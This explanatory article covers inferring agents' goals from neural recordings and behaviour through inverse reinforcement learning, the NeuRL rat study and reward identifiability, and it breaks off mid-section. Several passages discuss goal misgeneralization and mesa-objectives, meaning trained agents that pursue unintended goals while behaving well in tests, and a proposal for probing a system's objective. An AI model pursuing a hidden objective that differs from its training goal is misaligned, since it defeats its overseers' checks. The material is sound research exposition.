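# Decoding an Agent's Goals from Neural Activity

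## What counts as a goal, and what can be recorded

Decoding an agent's goals from neural activity means using signals inside an animal, a person or an artificial system to infer what it is trying to achieve. An agent here is anything that chooses actions in response to its situation. The signals may be the electrical pulses of nerve cells, the level of a chemical such as dopamine, a brain scan, or the numbers that the units of an artificial network produce as it runs. The work draws on neuroscience, where decoding is a standard tool, and on AI safety research, where researchers worry that a trained system may pursue something its builders never intended.

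A mouse in a maze walks straight to a corner that contains a piece of cheese and a small light. It may be after the cheese or the light, or it may just have a habit of going to that corner, and its path looks the same in every case. Recording from the mouse's brain might help distinguish these explanations, for instance if some cells respond to cheese wherever it lies and the mouse's turns follow the activity of those cells.

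The same ambiguity arises in artificial agents. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), a simulated mouse earns a point for collecting cheese in a maze. When a dish is on the same square as the cheese, a shortest path to one is also a shortest path to the other. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an earlier experiment in which an agent was trained with the cheese always in the upper right of the maze. When the experimenters moved the cheese, the agent ignored it and still went to the upper right corner.

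### The vocabulary, worked out on the maze

A state is the agent's situation at one moment, which here means the square the mouse stands on and the positions of the cheese and the light. An action is a step to a neighbouring square. A reward function assigns each state or action a number for how desirable it is in itself. In this example, it gives 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 for everything else. The policy gives the probability that the mouse takes each action in each state.

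Value is the total reward the agent can expect from a state onwards, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. If γ = 0.9 and the run ends at the cheese, the square next to the corner has a value of 1, the square before it 0.9, and the one before that 0.81. The mouse gets reward only at the corner, but value rises along the corridor towards it, so a signal that climbs as the mouse approaches looks more like value than reward.

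The prediction error compares what the agent expected with what it got:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward received, V(s) is the value the agent assigned to the old state, and V(s′) is the value of the new one. On its first visit the mouse expects nothing, so the step onto the cheese gives δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. Once it has learned the values, the same step gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, because the mouse expected the cheese. If someone has taken the cheese away, δ is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) counts the link between prediction errors and dopamine cells among the most celebrated successes of computational neuroscience.

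If the reward function had rewarded the light instead of the cheese, every value and every prediction error would be the same as long as both objects were in the corner. Even a perfect recording of value couldn't show which of the two the mouse was rewarded for. The experimenter would have to find a signal that responds to only one of them, or separate them, for example by removing the cheese. A mouse rewarded for the light would then still get what it expected, so δ would be 0, while for a mouse rewarded for the cheese it would be −1.

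A reward function is also only one way to write down a goal. If the reward for cheese were 2 instead of 1, the mouse would rank its routes exactly as before, so Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat the numbers as notation whose meaning lies in the preferences they express. They also restate a theorem that, in any finite environment like the maze, there is at least one way to sort policies into acceptable and unacceptable that no reward function of the current state can capture. Anyone using a method that outputs such a reward function is therefore assuming that the agent's goal can be expressed as one.

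According to Abel and Ho, a goal differs from a habit in that it steers behaviour rationally and combines with new knowledge. In their example, a rat has learned where the water is in a maze, and the experimenter then moves the water. If the rat stops going to the old place with minimal further training, that counts as evidence for a goal. If it keeps going there, it was probably acting out of habit.

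### Behavioural objective, internal objective, training reward

The phrase "what the agent is optimising for" can mean at least three things. The *behavioural objective* is the reward function that best explains what the agent does. Inferring it from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The *internal objective* is the information inside the agent that determines which outcomes its choices are directed at. The *training reward* is the score engineers used to train an artificial agent.

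*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) draws this distinction, calling the internal objective the "mesa-objective" and the training objective the "base objective". In its example, an agent is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same score throughout training. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the agent may head skilfully for the furniture. In that case, its internal objective was to reach something red, although the training reward was for reaching doors. Its behavioural objective fitted both descriptions during training.

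Animals have no training reward in the engineer's sense. The nearest counterpart is natural selection, which Hubinger and colleagues use as a loose analogy. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet some people choose not to have children.

Any object has a behavioural objective, so identifying one may not be useful. A bottle cap, for example, "optimises" for behaving like a bottle cap. Attributing an internal objective to a system is a stronger claim, and Hubinger and colleagues restrict the term to systems that search through possible outputs or plans and score them against an explicit criterion. That is narrower than the definition above, which also covers a network that uses learned shortcuts to steer towards cheese. They concede that it is unclear whether search is necessary, or sufficient, for coherent objectives.

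*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, because any score reflects how well a system fits somebody's formal model of goals. Behavioural measures depend on what the model assumes about agents, and probes of internal states depend on how one interprets those states. This is a serious objection to giving a system a goal-directedness score of 0.8. It is a weaker objection to a prediction such as "if this signal is altered, the mouse will turn left", because an experiment could show that to be false under any theory of goals.

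### What a decoder might be after

Papers on decoding goals differ in what they try to recover, and success at one task says little about the others.

The easiest kind of goal to picture is the current target, the thing the agent is pursuing right now. A mouse that is both hungry and thirsty may go for food this minute and water the next. *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time* recorded many hundreds of neurons at once, from the frontal cortex down to the midbrain, while hungry and thirsty mice made this choice. In the notation above, a current target is a reward function that gives reward only at the target. It can change within seconds while the animal's broader motives stay the same.

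Other studies decode the value the agent places on its options, such as how much reward the mouse expects from the left arm and from the right. This signal can explain a choice without revealing what made the option attractive.

The most ambitious aim is to decode the reward function behind all of the mouse's behaviour, which would explain why it wants food at one time and water at another, and how it would trade them off. In animals, this function may not be fixed. Mineault and colleagues point out that the brain generates its rewards internally, splits them among many drives, lowers them as the animal gets its fill, and revises them over a lifetime. *Subjective functions* (2025) suggests that the search for a single objective function may itself be misguided, because people so readily make up new ones.

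### What the instruments measure

| Recording | What it picks up | Finest grain |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes | Electrical pulses of neurons, through electrodes beside them | Single neurons, milliseconds |
| Calcium imaging | Light from a fluorescent protein that brightens as a firing neuron takes in calcium | Single neurons, slower than spikes |
| Fibre photometry | Pooled fluorescence through one optical fibre, from calcium or from a dopamine sensor | A patch of tissue, fractions of a second |
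| fMRI (functional magnetic resonance imaging) | Changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity | Very many neurons together, seconds |
| fNIRS (functional near-infrared spectroscopy) | The same blood response, by light shone through the scalp | A patch of outer cortex, seconds |
| Network activations | The number each unit produces for an input | Single units, exact |

The scale of spike recording has grown quickly. Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication*, put two new probes into mice trained to lick in complex sequences, recorded on 3,072 channels at once, and decoded the details of movement from more than 20 brain regions. According to *Inpainting the Neural Picture*, the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration that runs one standard experiment at many sites, has pooled recordings aimed at 279 brain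 areas in 139 mice from 12 labs. The recordings from any single mouse cover far fewer areas. In the 20 sessions that paper uses, the probes recorded from three to seven of its eight chosen areas at a time.

Each instrument limits which of the quantities above a researcher can measure. Fibre photometry can follow dopamine in a moving mouse, but it sums the signal near the fibre tip, so opposite responses from two groups of cells can cancel out. An fMRI signal averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons, as Mineault and colleagues note, but it preserves some of the geometry, so situations that evoke very different activity still look different in the scan.

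fNIRS is cheap and wearable, and its users often want something other than the wearer's goal. *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (2025) relates the blood response in a person's prefrontal cortex to how well an artificial agent is doing, as a step towards training agents on brain signals, and *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026) uses such signals as feedback for robots. The decoded quantity there is a person's reaction to somebody else's performance, which would then serve as the robot's training reward.

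Artificial networks are easier to measure than brains. A researcher can read every activation without noise, rerun the same input, and overwrite any activation while the network runs. Neuroscientists have no comparable access to brains, and Mineault and colleagues describe only very limited ways to change activity in a living circuit.

### How a decoder works

A decoder is a statistical model that predicts some variable from recorded activity. *Machine Learning for Neural Decoding* (Glaser, Benjamin and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual procedure. The researcher divides the recording into short time bins of, say, 50 milliseconds and counts each neuron's spikes in each bin. To predict which way a mouse will turn, the model might use the last four bins from 100 neurons, or 400 spike counts per prediction. The model is a classifier if the variable is a category, such as left or right, and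 a regression if it is a quantity, such as speed or value. A decoder applied to an artificial network's activations is usually called a probe.

With 400 inputs and a few hundred examples, a flexible model can fit the noise and score almost perfectly on the data it has seen, so researchers hold some data back for testing. *NeuroDecodeR*, a software package for such analyses, describes the common procedure, which is to split the data into k parts, train on all but one, test on the one left out, and repeat until every part has been used for testing. Glaser and colleagues warn that neighbouring predictions are statistically dependent because they share bins of activity. Holding out whole runs through the maze is therefore safer than holding out scattered moments.

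The meaning of a good decoding score depends on which data were held out for testing. *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization* trained a decoder to distinguish high-value from low-value options on one side of a screen, then tested it on the 10% of trials held back from that side and on all the trials from the other side. Success on the held-back trials shows that the activity distinguishes high from low value on that side, while success on the other side shows that the code for value carries over from one location to another.

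### Present is weaker than used

High decoding accuracy shows that the recorded activity contains information about a variable, but not that the agent uses it. Glaser and colleagues point out that a powerful enough decoder could classify images from retinal recordings, because everything the animal sees passes through the retina, but this wouldn't mean that the retina's job is to classify images. Information that appears before a movement isn't necessarily used to produce it either. Activity in the somatosensory cortex, which handles touch and body position, can predict an upcoming movement because the motor cortex has sent it a copy of its command.

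In a causal test, which is stricter, the experimenter changes the signal and checks whether behaviour changes as predicted. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, ran one on a network from the cheese experiments, which sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner where the cheese used to be. About halfway through the network, they found 11 of 128 channels whose activations marked the location of the cheese. They then replaced those activations with ones from a different maze. The network's most likely move at the fork between cheese and corner changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was somewhere else, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

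The gap between 40% and 11% is good evidence that the network uses these channels to locate cheese. The 11% shows that the channels also carry other information. Moving the real cheese steered the network better than any edit did, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too. But using the cheese's location is not enough to make cheese a goal, because a network built to avoid cheese would also need to represent the cheese's location.

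### Why anyone wants this

Neuroscientists can use recordings to rule out explanations that fit an animal's behaviour. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026) trained artificial agents on several candidate objectives, then compared them with fruit flies on how they turned and whether their internal activity predicted turns seconds ahead. Agents trained on some objectives matched the flies' average turning bias or behaved predictably, but did not reproduce the signal that predicts turns in the fly brain.

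Mineault and colleagues want to apply the results to machines. Their roadmap for how neuroscience could help AI safety includes a proposal to infer the brain's loss functions. A loss function is the score that a learning system adjusts itself to lower. If researchers knew what human brains are built to pursue, engineers could copy the drives behind cooperation and caution and leave out aggression and power-seeking. The roadmap considers three ways to find out: researchers could train networks on different objectives and see which networks come to resemble the brain, study the brain's reward system using prediction errors or IRL, or catalogue evolutionarily ancient drives.

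The roadmap acknowledges obstacles, especially on the route through trained networks. Scores on Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks vision networks by how well they match brain recordings, had been flat for six years. In one comparison, a network trained to predict the next word and one trained to translate German into English did equally well at predicting the brain responses of English speakers listening to podcasts. The listeners' brains were presumably not optimising for German translation, so a good match to brain activity is weak evidence that the brain shares the network's objective.

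AI safety researchers face a more urgent version of the problem, because a system might behave well in every test while pursuing some other goal. A 2023 proposal for "objective detection" would have an overseer read a system's objective from its activations before the system acts on that objective. It defines the objective as the criterion the system's internal machinery uses to select actions. That criterion must depend on information about the target, so the overseer trains probes for each candidate target and checks which one the later layers represent. In a test on maze networks, probes could read the cheese's location from the middle and later layers of a cheese-seeking network. They could read the location of a red gem, which the network did not need, only about as well as in an untrained network.

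The trial worked partly because the researchers already knew the candidate goals. The method cannot distinguish a network that seeks the cheese from one that avoids it. It also fails for a network that heads for the top-right corner, because every network tested tracked that corner regardless of its goal.

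## Inferring rewards from behaviour and finding them in neural activity

Researchers rarely have a ready list of candidate goals to test in an animal, so many start from its behaviour. They use IRL to find a reward function that would explain what the animal does, then look for brain activity that tracks this reward. Mineault and colleagues cite several studies of this kind and note that researchers generally use the brain data last, to compare with the reward they have already inferred.

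The first stage uses a record of states and actions, plus a model of how actions change the state, to infer a numerical reward for each state or action. The second stage fits a map from neural activity at the same moments to those rewards. Any mistake in the first stage carries over into the second, because the inferred rewards are its only definition of reward.

### From choices to rewards

A standard choice for the first stage is maximum-entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008. It needs a rule for how rewards turn into choices. If the rule were "always take the best action", a single slip by the mouse would rule out an otherwise good reward function. The method therefore assumes a *Boltzmann policy*, under which better actions are more likely but worse ones still happen:

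π(a|s) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ_b exp Q(s,b)

Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s. It consists of the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the action leads:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

P(s′|s,a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. In maximum-entropy IRL, V(s) = log Σ_b exp Q(s,b), a softened version of the value of the best action. Some later methods use the plain maximum.

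Many policies would visit the water and the nest as often as the mouse did. The method is named for choosing the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most random one, so that it adds no preference the data don't support. The exponential form follows from that requirement.

The researcher then describes each state by features, such as "there is water here" or "this is the nest", and gives each feature a weight. The reward of a state is the weighted sum of its features, r(s) = w·φ(s). Fitting means finding the weights that make the observed actions most probable, which is the same as maximising the log-likelihood:

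L(w) = Σ_t log π_w(a_t|s_t)

The computer starts with arbitrary weights, works out the values and policy they imply, then adjusts the weights. Each weight changes according to how much of its feature the animal collected minus how much the current policy would collect on average. If the real mouse reaches water more often than the simulated one, the weight on water goes up. The fitting stops when the two amounts match.

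Suppose a mouse comes to a fork 100 times and goes left 80 times. The left arm leads to water and the right arm to the nest, and each run ends when the mouse reaches either one. If we fix the reward for the nest at 0, the only unknown is w, the reward for water, and the probability of going left is exp(w) / (exp(w) + 1).

| Reward for water, w | Probability of left | Log-likelihood | Actual minus expected left turns |
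|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −69.3 | +30 |
| 1 | 0.73 | −51.3 | +6.9 |
| 1.39 | 0.80 | −50.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.88 | −52.7 | −8.1 |

The best fit is w = log(80/20) ≈ 1.39, which only restates the turn counts in different units. The inferred reward depends on more than the counts when the water is delayed. If the water were one forced step further along the left arm, with γ = 0.9, its reward would have to be 1.39/0.9 ≈ 1.54 to produce the same 80 turns, because the mouse would be choosing it despite the delay.

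The number 1.39 depends on more than thirst. Adding 10 to both rewards would leave every probability unchanged, which is one of several reasons why inferred rewards are not unique. If the mouse went left only 60 times, we would infer w ≈ 0.41 whether it was only mildly thirsty or was very thirsty but easily distracted, because the Boltzmann policy represents inconsistent choices as a weak preference. The calculation also assumes that the mouse knows which arm has the water.

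### NeuRL: from a rat's lever to its spikes

*NeuRL* (Kalweit, Kalweit and colleagues, 2022) is the clearest worked example of the full two-stage method. Rats pressed a lever and had to hold it for 1.6 seconds, until a vibration on the paw cued them to let go. If they released it within the next 0.6 seconds, they got sugar water. Training took 40 sessions over two months. The researchers recorded from two rats, with 30 neurons and 104 trials in one and 33 neurons and 184 trials in the other. The neurons were in the rostral forelimb area, which helps plan and prepare paw movements. Some cells in this area project directly to the caudal forelimb area, which carries the movements out.

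To apply IRL, Kalweit and colleagues cut each trial into steps of 0.2 seconds. The state is roughly the time since the press, and at each step the rat can hold or release. They then solved for the reward directly, without the trial and error of ordinary fitting. Under a Boltzmann policy, the difference in value between two actions equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities. Subtracting the part of the value that lies in the future leaves the immediate reward:

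r(release) − r(hold) = log[π(release)/π(hold)] − γ[V(after release) − V(after hold)]

The calculation starts with the final states of a trial, which have no future, and works backwards. In a made-up example, the rat releases 80% of the time at some step, so the log odds of releasing are 1.39. Suppose releasing ends the trial, with no future value, while holding leads to a state worth 1. With γ = 0.9, the reward for releasing must then exceed the reward for holding by 1.39 + 0.9 = 2.29. The extra 0.9 offsets the discounted future value the rat gives up by releasing.

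When Kalweit and colleagues turned these rewards back into a policy, its distribution of release times was identical to the real one. This match is guaranteed, because each combination of time step and action has its own reward, so the method can reproduce any set of release probabilities, including those of a lever wired to a random timer. A perfect fit at this stage is therefore no evidence that the rat was maximising anything.

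The method could fail at its second stage, in which Kalweit and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the inferred reward from the spikes in each time step. Given spikes from a trial not used in training, the network predicted a reward for each step. They computed values from these rewards, then a Boltzmann policy from the values, and counted a release as predicted wherever its probability exceeded 0.6. They tested this by tenfold cross-validation over trials. They compared the method with logistic regression and a neural-network classifier, which both predict actions directly from neural signals, and with a random controller.

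| Method | Rat 1, exact step | Rat 1, within two steps | Rat 2, exact step | Rat 2, within two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuRL | 36% | 59% | 44% | 70% |
| Neural-network classifier | 21% | 37% | 34% | 52% |
| Logistic regression | 15% | 29% | 33% | 47% |
| Random controller | 4% | 29% | 12% | 46% |

The paper's headline gain of "up to 15%" appears to mean 15 percentage points, the difference between 36% and 21% in the first rat. The difference in the second rat is 10 points.

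The gain is real within this comparison, but the baselines were weak. Within two steps, logistic regression did no better than random guessing in one rat and hardly better in the other. The 0.6 threshold may partly explain this. A rat releases the lever once per trial and holds it at every earlier step, so a classifier trained one step at a time gets mostly examples of holding and may seldom give release a probability that high.

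Because the spikes were so sparse, Kalweit and colleagues also gave the model the time since the start of the trial as an input. The cue in this task always comes at 1.6 seconds, so elapsed time alone is a good predictor of when a trained rat will let go. None of the four methods used elapsed time without the spikes, so it is unclear how much of the 36% came from the neurons.

Their inhibition experiment is more interesting because it comes close to a causal test. Kalweit and colleagues had used light to tag and identify 10 neurons that project from the planning area to the execution area. Six of these fired more in the response window. In the model, they set the activity of 60%, 80% or all of these neurons to zero during that window and recomputed the rewards. The model's releases then came later, and the delay grew with the number of neurons silenced. They then silenced the same kind of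 cell in four other rats, using a protein that shuts neurons down under light, in a quarter of the trials.

Reaction times also rose in the real rats. Silencing the cells during the hold period had no significant effect in the model or the animals. Neither logistic regression nor the classifier reproduced this pattern. So the map from spikes to reward correctly predicted the effect of an intervention it was not trained on, though only the direction of the effect, since the simulated and real rats were different animals with different reaction times.

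It is less clear that the prediction was about reward, because a motor command would give the same result here as a reward for releasing. These cells send input to the area that moves the paw. If they simply helped trigger the release, silencing them would delay it, and silencing them while the rat was holding still would have little effect.

### Objectives that switch or drift

Unlike a rat at a lever, an animal left to itself for hours has no single obvious goal, so a single reward function would average its thirst, fatigue and curiosity. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work that accepted this limit and used one reward function each for flocking pigeons, migrating shearwaters and worms crawling through temperature gradients. The worm study, *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse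 reinforcement learning* (2018), found different strategies in fed and unfed worms. Because the experimenter controls feeding, it is a useful outside check on an inferred motive.

Later models let the reward function change within a recording. The first of these had it drift smoothly, and later ones had it jump between a few separate reward functions. Ke and colleagues made the jumps depend on the animal's location, since a mouse still near the water port has probably just drunk and is likely to want something else next. They also let each reward depend on the last few states. This quickly increases the computation needed, because in a labyrinth of 127 positions, a history of just two positions gives 16,129 combined states.

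Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, replaced this bookkeeping with a small recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of the animal's behaviour so far and uses it to estimate which objective is active. The fitting procedure first divides responsibility for each step among the objectives. If the network assigns equal probability to "water" and "home", and the mouse makes a turn that the water policy would make 80% of the time and the home policy 20%, then water gets 80% of the responsibility for that turn. The procedure then refits each objective's reward function, weighting each step by that objective's share of responsibility, and repeats both stages until the estimates stabilise.

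Sheng and colleagues first tested the model on a simulated agent whose objectives they knew. The agent headed for a goal but grew more likely to give up each time it hit a barrier. The model recovered the goal-seeking, the giving-up and the moment of the switch. They then used recordings of ten thirsty mice that each spent seven hours in a dark labyrinth, where a port gave water at most once every 90 seconds. With three objectives, the model found one that led to the water, one that led home, and one labelled exploration. Its log-likelihood on held-out data was −0.65, against −0.73 for the method of Ke and colleagues. If these figures are averages per step, the new model typically gave the mouse's actual move a probability of about 52%, compared with 48% for the old one.

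That is a modest improvement, and some of the result's tidiness comes from modelling choices. Sheng and colleagues chose three rewards, partly because the fit levelled off at four and partly to match the earlier study. For the mice, but not in their other experiments, they also penalised rapid switching between rewards, which favours long stretches under one reward. The exploration reward has no dominant target and the least decisive policy, so it may just capture whatever the other two fail to explain. It is also probably the most important of the three, since *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (2021), which produced the recordings, reports that exploration took up 90% of the animals' time in the maze and continued long after they had mastered the route to the water.

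Jha, Shi and colleagues continue this line of work in *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior* (1 October 2026). Their framework covers both rewards that switch and rewards that drift. In mice hunting crickets, they identified a small set of objectives that the animals switched between during a trial. In mice learning to navigate a labyrinth with cues, they tracked how the inferred rewards drifted as the mice learned.

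Jha and colleagues' models predicted actions held out from the fitting in both datasets. The models also generated long stretches of behaviour that reproduced key features of the animals' performance. This second test is harder to pass because mistakes add up when a model runs freely, whereas in one-step prediction each new prediction starts from what the animal actually did.

A model that predicts held-out actions has captured regularities in behaviour, but it need not include a reward. *Decoding behavior with minimal and interpretable agent models* (2026) describes mice choosing between two ports, one of which gave water 80% of the time and the other 20%, with a small chance that the ports would swap probabilities after each trial. The study fitted controllers with a handful of internal states to 126 sequences of choices and scored them on 33 others. Such a controller consists of rules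 for what to do next given the last outcome, so fitting it requires no assumption about what the mouse wants. *Implications of hierarchical Markov models of behavior* (2026) makes the more general point that a model of which action tends to follow which is a description, and that saying the animal acts to maximise an intrinsic reward requires a further assumption.

Held-out actions from an unchanged maze can't distinguish a goal from a habit either. To tell them apart, the experimenter would have to change something, such as where the water is. The labyrinth result is also ambiguous because a mouse that wants water throughout, but only gradually learns where to find it, could look like a mouse whose rewards are changing.

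Jha and colleagues infer the animal's objective from moment to moment using behaviour alone. They offer this estimate as a basis for studying how the brain organises natural behaviour, so the second stage, finding the objective in neural activity, remains to be done. Jha's project description, *Characterizing Goal-driven Dynamics Underlying Naturalistic Behavior* (2025), likewise presents goal-driven models of foraging macaques and rodents as preparation for work on neural mechanisms. *Spontaneous behavior is a succession of self-directed tasks* (Weinreb, Kannan and colleagues, 2026), a related study that shares two authors with the October paper, found that freely exploring mice organise their small movements into states lasting seconds, each resembling a task. It also raised the question of how the prefrontal cortex might support these states, which at least suggests a place to look.

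### Looking for the inferred reward in the brain

Other groups have gone on to the second stage with simpler, fixed rewards. In *Inverse reinforcement learning captures value representations in the reward circuit*, Lee, Oh and Ahn (2024) asked ten students in an fMRI scanner to drive a simulated car on a motorway as fast as possible without crashing. A motorway has far too many states to list their rewards in a table, so they used adversarial IRL, a version in which deep neural networks represent the reward, and trained it separately on each driver.

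They then averaged the inferred reward over the 12 seconds before and after each overtaking manoeuvre and compared its time course with that of the blood-oxygen signal. In the striatum, a deep brain structure central to reward learning, the correlation was 0.76 in the dorsal caudate and 0.49 in both the nucleus accumbens and the putamen. For crashes, the inferred reward had no substantial association with the signal.

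The paper describes the study as preliminary, and the statistical evidence is weaker than the reported p-value suggests. The scanner took an image every 1.2 seconds, so the 24-second window holds about 20 images. With 20 independent points, a correlation of 0.49 would give a p-value of about 0.03, but the paper reports p < 0.0001. Moreover, neighbouring points on smooth curves are not independent, and any two signals that rise and fall around the same event will correlate to some degree.

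Overtaking also involves pressing buttons, changing lanes and watching another car go past. Lee and colleagues corrected for head movements and button presses in a separate analysis, and found that striatal activity rose at overtaking and fell at crashes. They describe no such correction for the time courses. The crash result is a problem for a reward interpretation, because the inferred reward did not track the striatum's response to crashes. Crashes may have been too rare for IRL to learn how bad they were.

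In a newer study from the same laboratory, *A naturalistic reinforcement learning paradigm for characterizing real-world risky behavior*, Jeong and Ahn (2026) had 309 people guide a character across busy roads. They checked the rewards inferred from people's actions against a separate measure, how much risk people said they took in life. Rewards inferred for specific situations, such as stepping out in front of an approaching car, predicted these answers with a correlation of 0.31 on held-out participants, compared with 0.22 for simple summaries such as the share of attempts that ended in a collision. The inferred rewards therefore contain information about the person that the summaries miss, though they explain only about a tenth of the variation in the answers. Jeong and Ahn leave brain imaging to future work.

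Researchers building brain-machine interfaces, which turn neural activity into commands, have used neural recordings from rats in the IRL step itself. In *Estimating Reward Function from Medial Prefrontal Cortex Cortical Activity*, Tan, Shen and colleagues (2022) recorded from the medial prefrontal cortex of a rat learning which of two levers to press, and used IRL to extract an internal reward from that activity. A movement decoder trained with this reward performed about as well as one trained with the water reward. A follow-up by Tan, Zhang and colleagues, *Hidden Brain State-Based Internal Evaluation Using Kernel Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, first compressed the activity into a few hidden variables, and reported better and steadier decoding over several days than other methods achieved.

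This is useful to an engineer, since a device could keep learning when nobody is there to provide water. But it is limited evidence about goals, because a signal that reflects whether the last press was correct would also train a decoder well, even if it played no part in making the rat want to press.

Some similar-sounding research studies how the brain infers someone else's goals, not how to decode a person's own goals from their neural activity. Collette, Pauli and colleagues (2017), in *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain*, scanned people while they watched others choose between slot machines. They found that the observers performed IRL on the people they watched, working out what those people preferred instead of just copying them.

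### What the neural map can and cannot add

The two-stage method infers the reward from behaviour and then trains the neural map to reproduce it, so the map cannot correct errors in the inferred reward. If the mouse at the fork goes left 80 times out of 100 because of an old habit, IRL will still assign 1.39 to the water, and the map will learn whatever pattern of spikes goes with that value.

That pattern can easily appear in cells that don't encode reward. In the fork example, the inferred reward is 1.39 on every left turn and 0 on every right turn, so a cell that fires when the mouse leans left correlates perfectly with it, as does a cell that responds to the smell of water. The risk of mistaking such cells for reward cells is greatest when the recordings come from areas known to handle movement, as with NeuRL, and when each rewarding event has a distinct look and set of button presses,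 as with overtaking.

Activity recorded from a motor area may still reflect reward, though. Tarigoppula, Choi and colleagues (2020), in *Motor cortex encodes a value function consistent with reinforcement learning*, found that neurons in the primary motor cortex of monkeys respond to unpredictable rewards, and that their activity fits the kind of value function described earlier. Because the same area, and perhaps the same cells, can carry both reward and movement signals, experimenters have to design their experiments to distinguish the two.

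A minimal control predicts the inferred reward from position, movement, sensory events and elapsed time, then tests whether adding neural activity improves the prediction on held-out trials. None of the studies above reports this full comparison. Switching-reward models allow a sharper comparison, because a mouse may make the same turn at the same junction once when its inferred objective is water and once when its inferred objective is to return home. A cell whose activity differs between those two passes can't be responding only to the turn or the place. It might still be responding to a recent drink, so the experimenter would also have to match recent history.

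The neural map does add information about particular trials. For a given time step, NeuRL's behavioural stage gives the same reward on every trial, because it computes the reward from release probabilities over many trials. The spikes vary from one trial to the next, and if they predict on which trials this rat will let go early, they carry information that the averages don't. They also allow predictions about interventions, as in the silencing experiment. A version of that experiment could separate reward from movement by changing the reward and leaving the movement alone, for example by letting the rat drink its fill of sugar water before the session. If the decoded quantity is a reward, it should fall in a sated rat even on trials where the paw moves exactly as it did before.

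A more ambitious approach would use recordings alongside behaviour to infer the reward from the start, so that brain activity could rule out a reward function even if it fits the behaviour as well as another does. Mineault and colleagues think this might make IRL less dependent on assumptions about how rational the animal is. They describe the approach as underexplored, and add that IRL still works only in small state spaces, under assumptions that probably don't hold for a brain.

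## Why different goals fit the same data, and what recordings add

A goal is *identifiable* if the available data could distinguish it from every alternative. Reward functions generally aren't identifiable from an animal's behaviour alone, even with unlimited data, because different reward functions can fit that behaviour equally well. Neural recordings might rule out some of these, but others would fit even a perfect recording of prediction errors.

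### Rewards that lead to the same behaviour

A mouse is in a corridor of three squares, A, B and C. It gets a reward of 1 for entering C, where the run ends, and 0 for every other step. If the mouse walks straight to C and γ = 0.9, then V(B) = 1 and V(A) = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. C has a value of 0 because nothing follows it.

A mouse that gets the same reward whatever it does might also walk to C. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no experiment can rule this out, because an agent that is indifferent to everything can act exactly like one that isn't. They therefore require a method to work only for agents that care about something.

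Changing the units makes no difference either, as with the cheese worth 2 instead of 1. Amin and Singh show that, for agents that never stop, adding the same amount to every state's reward also makes no difference, so rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are equivalent to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. But our mouse stops at C, so adding a constant can change its best choice. If every step added 0.2 to the reward, a mouse at B would get 1.2 by entering C but 2 by pacing up and down forever.

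A less obvious change is *potential shaping*, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999. It assigns each state a number Φ, called its potential, and adds the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one to the reward for each step:

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose B has a potential of 0.5 and the other squares have 0. Stepping from A to B now gives a reward of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, stepping from B to C gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and stepping back from B to A gives −0.5. The value of B is 0.5, and the value of A is 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9. Value used to rise as the mouse approached C, but now it falls from A to B.

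The mouse still behaves the same way. Under the original reward, advancing from B is worth 1 and turning back is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Under the shaped reward, advancing is worth 0.5 and turning back is worth −0.5 + 0.81 = 0.31. The gap is 0.19 in both cases, and a Boltzmann policy depends only on the gap, so the mouse would even make mistakes equally often.

This works because the potential the mouse gains on entering a square is subtracted when it leaves. On a trip from A to B and back, the mouse gains 0.45 and then loses 0.5 one step later, which discounting reduces to 0.45. Over a whole run, the added terms sum to minus the potential of the starting square, whichever route the mouse takes. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a change to per-step rewards must have this form, apart from a change of units, to preserve the best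 policies whatever the environment and original reward.

Shaping can still cause problems when an inferred reward is reused. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) warns that a shaped reward may stop working when the environment changes. Suppose a researcher records the shaped reward as a number for each action, so that "step right at A" is worth 0.45. If someone then shuts a door between A and B, stepping right leaves the mouse at A. Each push at the door is still worth 0.45 under the recorded reward, or 4.5 in total with discounting, so the researcher would predict that the mouse will push at the door forever.

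### What prediction errors leave open

Now suppose an experimenter can record the mouse's prediction errors perfectly. The mouse knows the corridor well but occasionally slips from B back to A.

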